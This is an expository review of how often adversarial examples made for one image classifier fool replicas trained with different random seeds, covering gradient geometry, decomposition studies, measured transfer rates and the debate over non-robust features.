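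The equations can conflict only if one weight vector is a combination of the others. With three classifiers in a plane, this always happens. If two non-parallel classifiers must keep their scores, the only allowed perturbation is zero, so no perturbation can fool the third. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated vectors are almost never combinations of one another. BenShmuel calculates the typical angle between two random directions as 45° in two dimensions, 75.5° in 16 and 89.0° in 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. Among 100,000 random pairs in 3,072 dimensions, the smallest angle was 85.3°. The part of a network's gradient that depends on chance should therefore be nearly perpendicular to the corresponding part in a replica.

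Losing only a few directions also does little to hinder the attacker. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) confined attacks on ImageNet photographs to subspaces of the 150,528-dimensional input and related their success to the share of dimensions that remained. Giving up four dimensions reduces that share by less than 0.003%. But a protected network's gradient is not a random direction, and if it nearly coincides with the attacked network's gradient, losing it weakens the attack considerably, however many other dimensions remain.

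### Where the linear picture fails

A deep network is close to linear only near a given input. As the perturbation grows, the gradients of both networks change, and a direction that at first did not affect the protected network's score may start to lower it.

Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations that had a negative inner product with the loss gradient at the original image, so a linear approximation would have predicted a lower loss. They also found that perturbations became less correlated with that gradient as the allowed size increased. Two networks can therefore have nearly perpendicular gradients at an image and still share a decision boundary a little further away.

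The formulas are also derived for the $L_2$ norm and pixel values without limits. With an $L_\infty$ limit, or with pixels that are already black or white, the lengths are different. And since a real classifier has several wrong classes, the smallest change that fools one network may lead towards a different class than the smallest change that fools its replica.

### How well do the gradients of real networks agree?

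In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained the same convolutional network twice on MNIST from different initial weights and measured the angle between the two networks' loss gradients on each test image. They plotted the angles in a histogram and described the gradients as "somewhat correlated". As a baseline, they compared one network's gradients on random pairs of images and found no correlation.

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studied 50 trained copies of a model of the fruit fly's visual system that estimates the direction of motion in a video. The copies share an architecture and a training objective, though their release doesn't record exactly how the training data were split. On videos of moving stripes, the average cosine between two copies' gradients was 0.14, an angle of about 82°. For ordinary convolutional networks of the same size trained with different seeds, the average was −0.08, but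 this was based on only three pairs.

At a correlation of 0.14, the linear example predicts that a push must be seven times as long to fool a second network as to fool the first. Perturbations transferred between the fly models much more easily than that. Dhawan counted an attack as successful if the model's estimated direction was off by more than 90°. At a fixed size, about 1.4 times what was typically needed to fool one model, 61% of the perturbations also fooled another. This is probably partly because the perturbations contained real motion in the opposite direction. Plain stripes moving the other way also reversed the models' answers, at about twice the amplitude. Any model that detects motion should respond to such motion, whatever its gradient on the original video.

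Gradient agreement also depends on how the networks were trained. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, reduced each ImageNet classifier's gradient to a map of positive, negative and negligible values and compared the maps across 100 images. The maps showed almost no agreement among four ordinary classifiers with different architectures, but every pair was positively correlated among four classifiers trained on adversarial examples to make them robust. These results show that near-zero agreement isn't inevitable, but they can't show the effect of changing the seed because the networks differed in architecture.

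Mądry and colleagues had found the opposite effect with their digit classifiers, where the two networks' gradients became much less correlated after training on FGSM examples. The two results may be compatible, because FGSM training doesn't always make a network robust. On CIFAR-10, the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way resisted FGSM but had 0% accuracy against PGD. Such training may change the gradient mainly in ways that defeat a single-step attack.

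### How training brings the directions together

BenShmuel measured the angle between the adversarial directions of two fully connected networks at each step early in training, as they learned to tell cats from dogs. The angle started near 90° and fell below 40° after one step, but the networks' accuracy began to improve only at the third and tenth steps. The networks had received different batches of images, so the alignment didn't come from training on the same examples.

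In a fully connected network, a training step changes the weights into each first-layer unit by a weighted sum of the images in the batch. Photographs share broad patterns of light and dark, so these sums probably tend to lie along similar lines. BenShmuel measured an average angle of about 74° to 76° between the updates of two separate networks, compared with about 89° for random vectors. If the updates are large enough to outweigh the initial weights, the first-layer weights in both networks begin to line up. The gradient with respect to the input is a combination of those weights, so the adversarial directions line up too.

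The alignment was much stronger with Adam, a common optimiser, than with plain gradient descent, because Adam's first update is larger. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is usually small. Adam divides by the gradient's size, so its first step moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate.

These angles overstate how much the networks share, because BenShmuel replaced every angle above 90° with 180° minus that angle. A reported 40° can therefore mean that the two directions were 140° apart. At 140°, a perturbation that harms one network should help the other.

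The effect may last beyond the first steps. BenShmuel trained pairs of networks to tell airplanes from cars with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.0001. Both pairs reached about the same accuracy, but at the end of training, the angle between the two networks' adversarial directions differed greatly from one pair to the other. How similar two replicas' adversarial directions are therefore depends on training settings as well as data, although the experiment compares only a few pairs.

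### Separating the shared part from the rest

The subtraction that protects classifier B in the linear example also works on deep networks. In *Adversarial Example Decomposition*, He, Lou and colleagues (2018) used it to split a perturbation into a part specific to one trained network and a part common to its replicas. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and computed an ordinary perturbation by attacking one of them with an iterated FGSM. They then estimated the shared direction by attacking the average of the other nine, expecting the effects specific to each network to mostly cancel out. Finally, they subtracted the part of the ordinary perturbation that lay along the shared direction, which left the network-specific part.

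They tested all three perturbations on the original network, the nine networks used for the average, and five further replicas not used in the attack. Each perturbation could change a colour value by at most about 4 levels out of 255.

| Perturbation | Original network fooled | Nine averaged networks | Five new replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3% | 45.6% | 46.7% |
| Shared | 63.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% |
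| Network-specific | 60.2% | 19.8% | 20.3% |

The network-specific perturbation lost little of its effect on the original network, but it fooled the replicas on fewer than half as many images. The result was similar for DenseNet-121, a different architecture, where the perturbation fooled the original on 64.9% of images and new replicas on 29.6%. He and colleagues made the perturbation more selective by subtracting 1.2 times the shared part, so that it pushed the other networks slightly back towards the correct answer. It then fooled the original on 51.9% of images and the nine others on 11.3%.

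He and colleagues report average lengths of 1.319 for the network-specific part of the perturbation and 0.386 for the shared part. The two are perpendicular by construction, so the cosine between the ordinary perturbation and the estimated shared direction is about 0.28, and the network-specific part keeps 96% of the total length. In the linear model, a correlation of roughly 0.14 between every pair of replicas would produce that cosine. This estimate is rough, and its closeness to Dhawan's figure for a very different model may be a coincidence, but it fits the finding that selectivity makes an attack only slightly harder. Yet removing the small shared part cuts the transfer rate on new replicas from 46.7% to 20.3%, so that part accounts for much of the transfer.

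The same method can separate the influence of architecture. He and colleagues took the shared perturbation for one architecture and subtracted the direction that also worked on three others. The remainder, which they attribute to the architecture, worked better on new copies of the source architecture than on the others:

| Source architecture | New copies of the same architecture fooled | New copies of the other three |
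|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 36.9% | 30.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 43.1% | 26.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 44.8% | 26.2% |
| SENet-18 | 38.6% | 29.8% |

This separation is less complete, because the ResNet-18 remainder probably still contained quirks of the four copies used to make it. It fooled those copies on 52.4% of images but new copies on only 36.9%. The perturbation common to all the architectures, which the researchers attribute to the data, fooled every set of new networks on between 54.8% and 63.8% of images.

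A subtraction like this can split any vector into perpendicular parts, so the split alone doesn't show that seed, architecture and data are separate causes. The evidence for that comes from how the parts behave on networks the attacker hadn't used. The results are also old, and the networks were trained for only ten passes through the data. Longer training might change the proportions.

### How many directions do two networks share?

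Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many mutually perpendicular adversarial directions they could find around one image, and how many of those also fooled a second network. Their method relies on a simple limit. Suppose each of $k$ perpendicular directions must have at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the effect of a push straight along the gradient. The squares of these fractions can't add up to more than 1, so

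$$k\alpha^2 \le 1$$

An attacker who may perturb an input five times as far as necessary needs only $\alpha = 0.2$, which allows up to 25 directions. The number of available directions therefore grows rapidly with the size limit.

Tramèr and colleagues compared two fully connected MNIST networks of different depths and found an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions that fooled the first. Of these, 24.87 also fooled the second, so about 19 fooled only the first, even though the search was not designed to find selective directions. For two convolutional networks, an average of 15.18 directions fooled the first, and only 2.24 of those also fooled the second. The $L_2$ limit was 5, the same as turning 25 pixels from black to white, so most of these changes are fairly large.

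Combinations of directions transferred between networks more often than individual directions did. Random perturbations built from the 44 or so directions fooled the first fully connected network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. For the convolutional networks, the rates were 80% and 63%, even though few individual directions had transferred.

The two networks' boundaries were close together. Tramèr and colleagues moved inputs in an adversarial direction and reached one network's boundary after an average distance of 1.64. The second network's boundary was on average only 0.32 from the first. If the second boundary always lay further out, this would be like the linear example with a correlation of about 0.84. A selective example would then have to lie in the narrow band between the boundaries or in a different direction.

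Part of this closeness comes from the data. An attacker can move an image of a 3 towards the average 7 without using information about any particular network. In a test with only 3s and 7s, Tramèr and colleagues found that this shift reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to 39%, a deep network's from 99.3% to 43% and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. Accurate classifiers tend to use the difference between the class averages, which gives their weights a common component.

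Shared weaknesses are still not inevitable. Tramèr and colleagues added two pixels to each image of a 3 or a 7. The two pixels had the same sign in 7s and opposite signs in 3s. A quadratic classifier can multiply the two pixels together and use the result to tell the digits apart perfectly, but a linear classifier can't use this pattern. Before the change, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two classifiers. Afterwards, both were still easy to fool, but the small perturbations that fooled one didn't fool the other. Seed replicas have the same architecture and so can learn the same kinds of pattern, which makes their weaknesses less likely to be this completely separate.

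### Do decision boundaries repeat from seed to seed?

In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022), Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues compared networks over much larger areas of the input space. They chose three CIFAR-10 images and checked whether two networks predicted the same class at 2,500 points on the plane through all three. They repeated this for 500 sets of images and five training runs. Their reproducibility score is the average share of points on which the networks agreed.

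With standard gradient descent, ResNet-18 scored 83.7%, the older convolutional network VGG 80.9%, a vision transformer 75.1% and MLP-Mixer, a network without convolutions or attention, 66.5%. Wider convolutional networks tended to score higher. Here too, the result depends on the training method. An optimiser designed to find solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights raised ResNet-18's score to 87.2%, while Adam lowered it to 79.8%.

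Two ResNet-18 networks with 95.3% test accuracy disagree on about one in six points on the plotted planes, even though their class regions look alike. Most of these points are mixtures of different photographs, and each plane covers only two of the input space's 3,072 dimensions. Adversarial perturbations are much smaller than the distances plotted and usually leave the plane, so two networks can agree on most plotted points and still have nearly perpendicular gradients at the images themselves.

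The score can also vary within a given design. Somepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on data with 20% of the labels deliberately made wrong. When a network was only just wide enough to fit its training data, its class regions broke into many small fragments that changed from one run to the next. Much narrower and much wider networks both had fewer fragments and more repeatable boundaries.

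## How often does an example made for one network fool another that differs only in its random seed?

An adversarial example made for one network can fool another that differs only in its random seed anywhere from about 1% to 98% of the time, even within one study. The rate depends mainly on how far the attack pushes an image past the first network's decision boundary, and also on how the experimenter counts successes.

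### Ten seeds and ninety pairs

Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, trained ten copies of each of several architectures with different seeds. They describe this as a test of initialisation, but don't say whether the order of the training images also changed. They used each copy as the source of adversarial examples and the other nine as targets, which gives 90 pairs per architecture. For each pair, they used only the test images that both networks classified correctly. They attacked the source with 40 steps of untargeted PGD at a limit of 8/255, and counted any wrong label from the target as a transfer.

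For ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the attack fooled the source on an average of 9,085 of the 10,000 test images, nearly every image that both networks classified correctly. Of these, 8,166 ± 104 also fooled the target, a transfer rate of 89.9%. When the networks were trained with Adam, 8,915 of 9,080 transferred, or 98.2%.

The same networks gave very different results with a Carlini-Wagner attack that stops just past the boundary:

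| Architecture | Optimiser | PGD examples that transfer | Smallest-change examples that transfer | Size of PGD change, relative to smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | SGD | 89.9% | 3.9% | 7.9 times |
| ResNet-18 | Adam | 98.2% | 3.1% | 10.1 times |
| VGG11 with batch normalisation | SGD | 83.0% | 3.4% | 6.3 times |
| VGG11 with batch normalisation | Adam | 49.1% | 1.4% | 7.3 times |
| VGG11 | SGD | 58.6% | 6.3% | 5.2 times |
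| VGG11 | Adam | 51.8% | 1.9% | 6.3 times |

The last column compares average $L_2$ norms. In the linear model, a push about seven times as long as needed to fool the first network also fools a second, even if their gradients have a correlation of only 0.14. A limit of 8/255 allows a push of roughly that length, so a transfer rate of 90% doesn't require the replicas' gradients to be closely aligned.

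The same column may explain why Adam raised the rate for ResNet-18. The Adam networks were easier to fool, so an attack with the same limit pushed the image further past the boundary. This explanation doesn't fit the VGG networks, where Adam lowered the rate. For plain VGG11, part of the problem is that PGD often failed to fool the source network itself. It fooled the Adam networks on only 3,288 images, while the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled them on 8,277. The 51.8% rate therefore applies only to a minority of images that were easy to attack, and the 1,681 examples that transferred are only about 20% of the images available.

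Ravikumar and colleagues conclude that initialisation has no significant effect on transfer, because the rate hardly changed from one pair of seeds to another. For ResNet-18 trained with SGD, the standard deviation was 1.1 percentage points. No seed therefore produced an unusually good source or an unusually resistant target, but the networks may still have weaknesses they don't share. With the smallest-change attack, the standard deviation was even lower, at 0.3 points, although 96% of the examples failed to transfer.

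### A hundred targets

For *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici tested each example on many more replicas, training one digit classifier as the source and 100 others as targets that differed only in their initial weights. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 MNIST images. Their attack, a white-box version of HopSkipJump, moves along the source's decision boundary and returns points very close to it. On average, an example fooled 8% of the targets if any wrong label counted and 2% if the target had to give the same wrong label as the source.

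The experiment was repeated on CIFAR-10 with 101 copies of VGG-19 and 100 examples from each of 100 images. The averages rose to 36% for any wrong label and 23% for the same wrong label.

A third experiment used 102 copies of VGG-19, two as sources and 100 as targets. Katzir and Elovici attacked both sources with identical settings and checked whether each pair of matching examples had the same outcome on a target. The outcomes agreed in 80% of cases when success meant any wrong label and 82% when it meant the same wrong label, so changing the source's initial weights changed the outcome about one time in five. Much of this agreement came from pairs in which both examples failed, and it fell to 27% and 14% when the researchers excluded pairs in which neither example fooled any target.

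These lower figures still show more overlap than chance would produce. The 80% and 27% imply that both sources failed in about 73% of cases, both succeeded in 7%, and only one succeeded in the remaining 20%. Each source therefore succeeded about 17% of the time. If two sources with that success rate were unrelated, both would succeed in only about 10% of the cases where at least one did, compared with the 27% observed. This calculation assumes that a "case" is one example tested on one target, but the description doesn't make this clear. The 17% is also well below the 36% in the previous experiment, so the comparison is rough.

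### Why is an average rate not enough?

Suppose that 80% of examples transfer to a randomly chosen replica. This could mean that every example fools 80% of replicas, or that 80% of the examples fool every replica and the rest fool none. An attacker would much prefer the second case, because an example that fools one replica would then fool all of them, including ones the attacker has never seen.

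An experimenter can distinguish these possibilities by testing the examples on two target networks instead of one and recording the result for each example. Let $p_i$ be the share of all replicas that example $i$ fools. The share of examples that fool two randomly chosen replicas is the average of $p_i^2$, which equals the square of the average $p_i$ plus the variance of $p_i$ between examples. If every example has a $p_i$ of 0.8, the variance is zero and 64% of examples fool both replicas. If 80% of examples have a $p_i$ of 1 and the rest have a $p_i$ of 0, then 80% fool both.

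| Target networks | Share fooling all of them, if every example fools 80% of replicas | Share fooling all of them, if 80% of examples fool every replica |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 80% |
| 5 | 33% | 80% |
| 10 | 11% | 80% |
| 14 | 4% | 80% |

Two targets are enough to compare the patterns over a large set of examples, although several are safer in case one pair is unusually similar. Judging an individual example takes more targets. An example that fools 80% of replicas still has an 11% chance of fooling all ten targets in a test, and it takes 14 targets to bring the chance of fooling all of them below 5%.

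Katzir and Elovici tested on 100 targets, which is ample, and their CIFAR-10 results are closer to the all-or-nothing pattern. If the average transfer rate is $m$, the standard deviation of $p_i$, the share of targets that example $i$ fools, is at most $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$. It reaches that maximum only if every example fools all the targets or none. Their average was 36%, which gives a maximum of 0.48. They found a standard deviation of 0.45, whereas 100 targets would produce only about 0.05 if every example were equally likely to transfer. Some examples must therefore have fooled more than nine-tenths of the targets, while many fooled few or none. Very few fooled all 100, so the pattern isn't strictly all-or-nothing.

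On MNIST, the standard deviation was 0.18 out of a possible maximum of 0.27, so the result fell between the two patterns. Most examples rarely transferred, and a few transferred often.

How often an example fooled other replicas depended more on the original image than on the particular perturbation. Among examples made from the same image, the average standard deviation was only 0.19 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on MNIST. Some images probably lie close to a decision boundary in nearly every replica, so many different perturbations can push them over it.

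Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker can't practically predict whether a given example will fool an unknown network. That conclusion is reasonable for an attacker who has one source network and needs near-certainty. But their data suggest that an attacker able to train many replicas could identify examples that fool most of them.

Ravikumar and colleagues report only averages in *TREND*, so their results for stronger attacks can't show whether the same tenth of the images resisted transfer in every pair of networks or different images resisted in each pair.

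### What else changes the rate?

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues tested two copies of Inception v3 on ImageNet photographs. When they raised the limit on perturbation size from 8 to 16 levels out of 255, the number of examples that fooled the copy they were made for grew by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the other copy grew by more than 20%.

Carlini-Wagner attacks with the same confidence setting can produce perturbations of different sizes. When Ravikumar and colleagues raised the confidence setting $\kappa$ from 0 to 30 for their ResNet-18 networks trained with SGD, the average $L_2$ norm of the perturbations rose from 0.18 to 0.99 and the transfer rate from 3.9% to 82.9%. For the networks trained with Adam, the norm reached only 0.27 and the transfer rate 25.1%. Someone who compared the networks only by confidence setting might wrongly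 conclude that the Adam networks shared far fewer weaknesses.

**Which images count.** The usual measure is the transfer rate, which *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) calls the fooling rate. Another option is to count the target's errors on every altered image. Kurakin and colleagues did both, with a limit of 16 levels:

| Attack on the first copy | Fooling rate on the second copy | Second copy's error on all altered images |
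|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56% | 52% |
| Iterated FGSM | 46% | 51% |
| Iterated, towards the least likely class | 13% | 32% |

Single-step FGSM has a higher fooling rate than its iterated version, but the overall error rates are almost equal. FGSM fooled the source on fewer images, and its fooling rate is probably higher because those images were easier to attack in general. In the last row, much of the 32% error would have occurred without an attack, because Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of unaltered images. Even the 13% may include some ordinary mistakes, because Kurakin and colleagues required only the source to classify the original image correctly. It is better to require this of both networks, as Ravikumar and colleagues did.

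Mądry and colleagues found that an iterative attack transferred better than a single-step one between two ordinarily trained copies of a small CIFAR-10 network. The second copy kept 32.9% accuracy on FGSM examples made for the first, but only 6.6% on examples made with seven steps of PGD. The researchers counted errors on all images, so an attack that succeeds only on easy images gains no advantage.

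**Adversarial training.** They also measured transfer between copies trained on PGD examples. All the attacks in this table used seven steps of PGD and a limit of 8 levels:

| Network and training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy when attacked directly | Accuracy on a replica's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary | 92.7% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| Small, PGD-trained | 79.4% | 47.1% | 57.7% |
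| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD-trained | 87.3% | 50.0% | 64.2% |

Mądry and colleagues conclude that training against a stronger attack reduces transfer. Part of the reduction occurs because fewer examples succeed in the first place. In the PGD-trained networks, examples made for a replica still caused about two-thirds of the accuracy loss that a direct attack did, compared with nearly all of it in the ordinary networks. The wide ordinary network did worse on a replica's examples than on examples made for it directly, which suggests that the direct attack was imperfect or that the two tests used slightly different settings.

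Transfer also depends on how the source network was trained. Examples made for a wide PGD-trained network reduced a PGD-trained replica to 64.2% accuracy, while those made for an ordinary network left it at 86.0%. Against an ordinary target, the PGD-trained source was much less effective, leaving accuracy at 79.7%. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that examples made for adversarially trained networks consistently transferred better, both within and across architecture families. Those comparisons don't isolate the seed, but they are another reason not to treat transfer as a fixed property of an architecture.

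A useful measurement would start with images that all the networks classify correctly, test several perturbation sizes, and record each example's result on each target, including any wrong label it receives. Several sizes are needed because the pair of networks with the most transfer at one size may not have the most at another. Ravikumar and colleagues report in their appendix that the curves for different pairs crossed when they plotted the number of transferred images against perturbation size, although they say that one size is representative in most cases.

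### Does each replica have its own weak spots?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, report that networks with the same architecture but different initial weights each have their own "vulnerable spots". This observation helped motivate their defence, which switches randomly between alternative sets of weights. As evidence, they plot the adversarial examples that the same attack found on several networks, using two randomly chosen input dimensions to show each example's position relative to the original image. The points are widely scattered.

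Wang and colleagues didn't test the plotted examples on the other networks, so the plot is compatible with a high transfer rate. An attack can find different adversarial examples for two networks even if each example fools both. Mądry and colleagues also found scattered points when they restarted PGD on a single network.

Two dimensions are also too few to reveal a weak common direction. If two perturbations have normally distributed values with a correlation of 0.14, they change a given pixel value in the same direction about 54% of the time. That would look like chance on a plot of two pixel values, but the combined effect over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can be enough to fool both networks.

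Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018) offer better evidence that adversarial examples don't routinely transfer, because they measured it in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*. They trained pools of networks from different random starting points, attacked one member, and tested the examples on a randomly chosen member. When they used a Carlini-Wagner attack, which seeks the smallest change that fools the attacked network, the examples mostly failed to transfer on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They argue that transfer depends on how severe the attack is and shouldn't be assumed.

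In another of their tests, adding slight random noise to the attacked network's own weights raised its accuracy on the smallest-change examples by as much as 69.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10. The benefit disappeared at higher confidence settings. An example that just crosses a boundary can thus stop working on almost the same network, so its failure on a replica is weak evidence that the replica has different weaknesses.

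Zhou and colleagues also used targeted PGD with a pool of ten networks. At a perturbation limit of 0.03, close to 8/255, the attacked CIFAR-10 network kept 43.5% accuracy and a network drawn at random from the pool kept 71.7%. The random draw sometimes picked the attacked network. If it did so one time in ten, the other nine averaged about 75%, compared with 84.2% on unaltered images, and lost about a quarter as much accuracy as the attacked network. This is far less transfer than in *TREND* at nearly the same perturbation size, but the attack was also much weaker. It took ten steps towards a chosen label, and the attacked network still classified over two-fifths of images correctly, while the *TREND* attack fooled ResNet-18 on nearly every image. The architectures also differed, so these results don't show how much each difference contributed.

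### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their seeds. They looked for perturbations that would each make a network classify 20 images of one class as another chosen class. These perturbations worked about as often on networks left out of the attack as on the attacked networks, or slightly less often, even though success required the network to give the chosen label.

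This is much stronger targeted transfer than Katzir and Elovici found, but the perturbations were probably much larger. The $L_\infty$ limits ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the smallest limit was about eight times 8/255, and the largest let the attacker replace the whole picture. A perturbation that must work on 20 images also can't depend on the details of any one of them, which may favour patterns that all the replicas respond to.

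Gupta and colleagues also tried perturbing the networks' internal activations rather than the image. These attacks worked on the source network but mostly failed on replicas. The researchers explain this using two networks that compute exactly the same function but whose internal coordinates are rotated relative to each other. Any altered image has the same effect on both, but an internal perturbation aimed along the first network's output weights generally points in an unrelated direction in the second. With $H$ internal dimensions, the average size of its effect on the second network is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of its effect on the first, or 3.5% for $H = 512$, and it is as likely to work against the attack as for it. Replicas can therefore respond similarly to images while representing them differently inside.

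In some settings, the training data may determine how alike those representations become. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that had to represent more features than they had internal dimensions. The features overlap, so an attacker can use one to disturb another. They argue that correlations in the data constrain how a network arranges its features. In their synthetic experiments, the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangements in different networks became more alike.

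Outside image recognition, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that examples made for one detector fooled it 90% of the time and fooled a detector retrained with a new seed 35% of the time.

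## What separates the weaknesses that networks share from those they do not?

A common explanation is that shared weaknesses come from patterns in the data that all the networks learned, while unshared ones come from accidents of a single training run. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that patterns in the data cause the shared weaknesses, and later that year Preetum Nakkiran produced adversarial examples that almost never fool other networks. The explanation fits most of the evidence, but it is hard to test because researchers often decide whether a weakness comes from the data by checking whether other networks share it.

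### Non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Take two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has done the worst possible within the size limit:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

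A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose that photographs of cats contain a faint texture and photographs of dogs contain its reverse, both too weak for a person to see. The texture predicts the class well, so a network trained only for accuracy is likely to learn it. But an attacker can reverse the texture with a tiny perturbation, causing the network to misclassify the image. Another network that learned the same texture will make the same mistake. Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer this way.

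### Training on images with the wrong labels

Their main test started with an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they chose a wrong label and ran 100 steps of targeted PGD, with an $L_2$ limit of 0.5, to make the network output that label. They stored the altered image under the wrong label, so to a person the new training set looks mislabelled throughout. They trained a new network on this set from scratch and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

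If the perturbations had exploited only accidents of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful about real photographs. It learned a good deal:

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine broad ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, always labelled as the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

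The last row reports the harder test, because the visible object consistently predicts the wrong answer. Every cat in the CIFAR-10 training set is labeled "deer", so a network that learned from the visible animals would call real cats deer. The new network gave such shifted answers on only 16.2% of test images. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the result reversed, with 5.8% of answers correct and 65.5% shifted. Small perturbations computed with a robust network apparently contain little that another network can learn from.

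To connect this with transfer, they trained five architectures on the next-class images. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that scored higher on ordinary photographs. We would expect this if both results depend on learning the same features, but five architectures are a small sample, and the comparison doesn't vary the seed.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, raised a different possibility. When labels are chosen at random, the visible object starts out unrelated to the label. But a small perturbation towards "dog" may make the picture slightly more dog-like in robust ways, and a new network could learn from that. Goh trained a linear model on only ten features from a robust linear classifier. With the random-label images, it reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that appears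 to be the ImageNet figure, and the CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%. Robust features could therefore account for at least a quarter of the improvement over guessing.

With next-class labels, the same method reached only 6.81%, worse than guessing, because the robust features point strongly to the original class and a small perturbation can't reverse them. Goh accepted that non-robust features probably explain most of the 43.7%, so that figure, though lower, is the better evidence for Ilyas's account.

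### Nakkiran's selective examples

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, changed the attack so that it would avoid shared features. The attacked network $f$ was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and the protected networks $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$ were ten more ResNet-18s trained from new random initial weights. For an image with true label $y$ and target label $t$, the attack minimises

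$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

The first term falls as the attacked network moves towards the target label. The second rises if the perturbation makes the protected networks less confident in the true label. For example, aeroplanes usually appear against blue sky, so an ordinary attack that makes a network label a dog as an aeroplane may make the picture bluer. The blue would also make the protected networks less confident that the picture shows a dog, so the second term would push the attack towards changes that affect only $f$.

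Nakkiran minimised this loss with ten steps of PGD and tested the results on a newly trained ResNet-18 that the attack had not used. Success required the chosen target label on both networks:

| Size limit | Attack | Attacked network fooled | New network fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$, 8/255 | Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| $L_\infty$, 8/255 | Selective | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| $L_2$, 2.5 | Ordinary PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% |
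| $L_2$, 2.5 | Selective | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The 0.8% is close to what we would expect with no transfer. A network that misclassifies 5% of unaltered images, with its errors spread evenly over nine wrong labels, would give any particular wrong label about 0.6% of the time. But Nakkiran counted only the target label, so the new network may have given other wrong labels more often.

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelled training, using the next class as the wrong label:

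| Size limit | Attack used to alter the images | Correct answers on ordinary images | Answers shifted to the next class |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$, 8/255 | Ordinary PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| $L_\infty$, 8/255 | Selective | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| $L_2$, 2.5 | Ordinary PGD | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| $L_2$, 2.5 | Selective | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on the selective examples learned to match the visible objects to their shifted labels and almost nothing else. A network trained on ordinary PGD examples with the $L_\infty$ limit also followed the visible objects more often than the perturbations, so the preference for non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found depends on how the attacker makes the images.

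In the next-class version, the new network might have failed to learn a useful signal in the selective perturbations because the visible objects were easier to learn. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, ruled this out by also using random labels, which are unrelated to the visible objects. Networks trained on ordinary PGD examples then reached 62.0% accuracy on real photographs, while those trained on selective examples reached 11.3%, barely better than guessing. The selective perturbations therefore contain very little that helps to classify real images.

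### A weakness with no predictive pattern behind it

Nakkiran also built a dataset that has no fragile pattern to learn. Each image is all white (every pixel near +1) or all black (every pixel near −1). Random noise shifts each pixel by up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier that averages the pixels can withstand any $L_\infty$ perturbation of up to 0.9.

A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels was far more fragile, and a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after a single pass through the data, and became fragile as it fitted the wrong labels. A white image labelled "black" lies very close to thousands of white images labelled "white", so the network can only fit them all if its output changes steeply over short distances, which lets an attacker change its answer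 with a small perturbation.

This shows that adversarial examples can arise without a non-robust feature in the data, but other networks might still share them. Two seed replicas trained on the same 10,000 images would have to fit the same wrong labels, so they might become fragile in the same places. Nakkiran doesn't report a transfer rate for this dataset. Training a replica on a fresh sample of images would help separate weaknesses caused by the particular training set from those caused by the seed.

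### How far do Ilyas and Nakkiran disagree?

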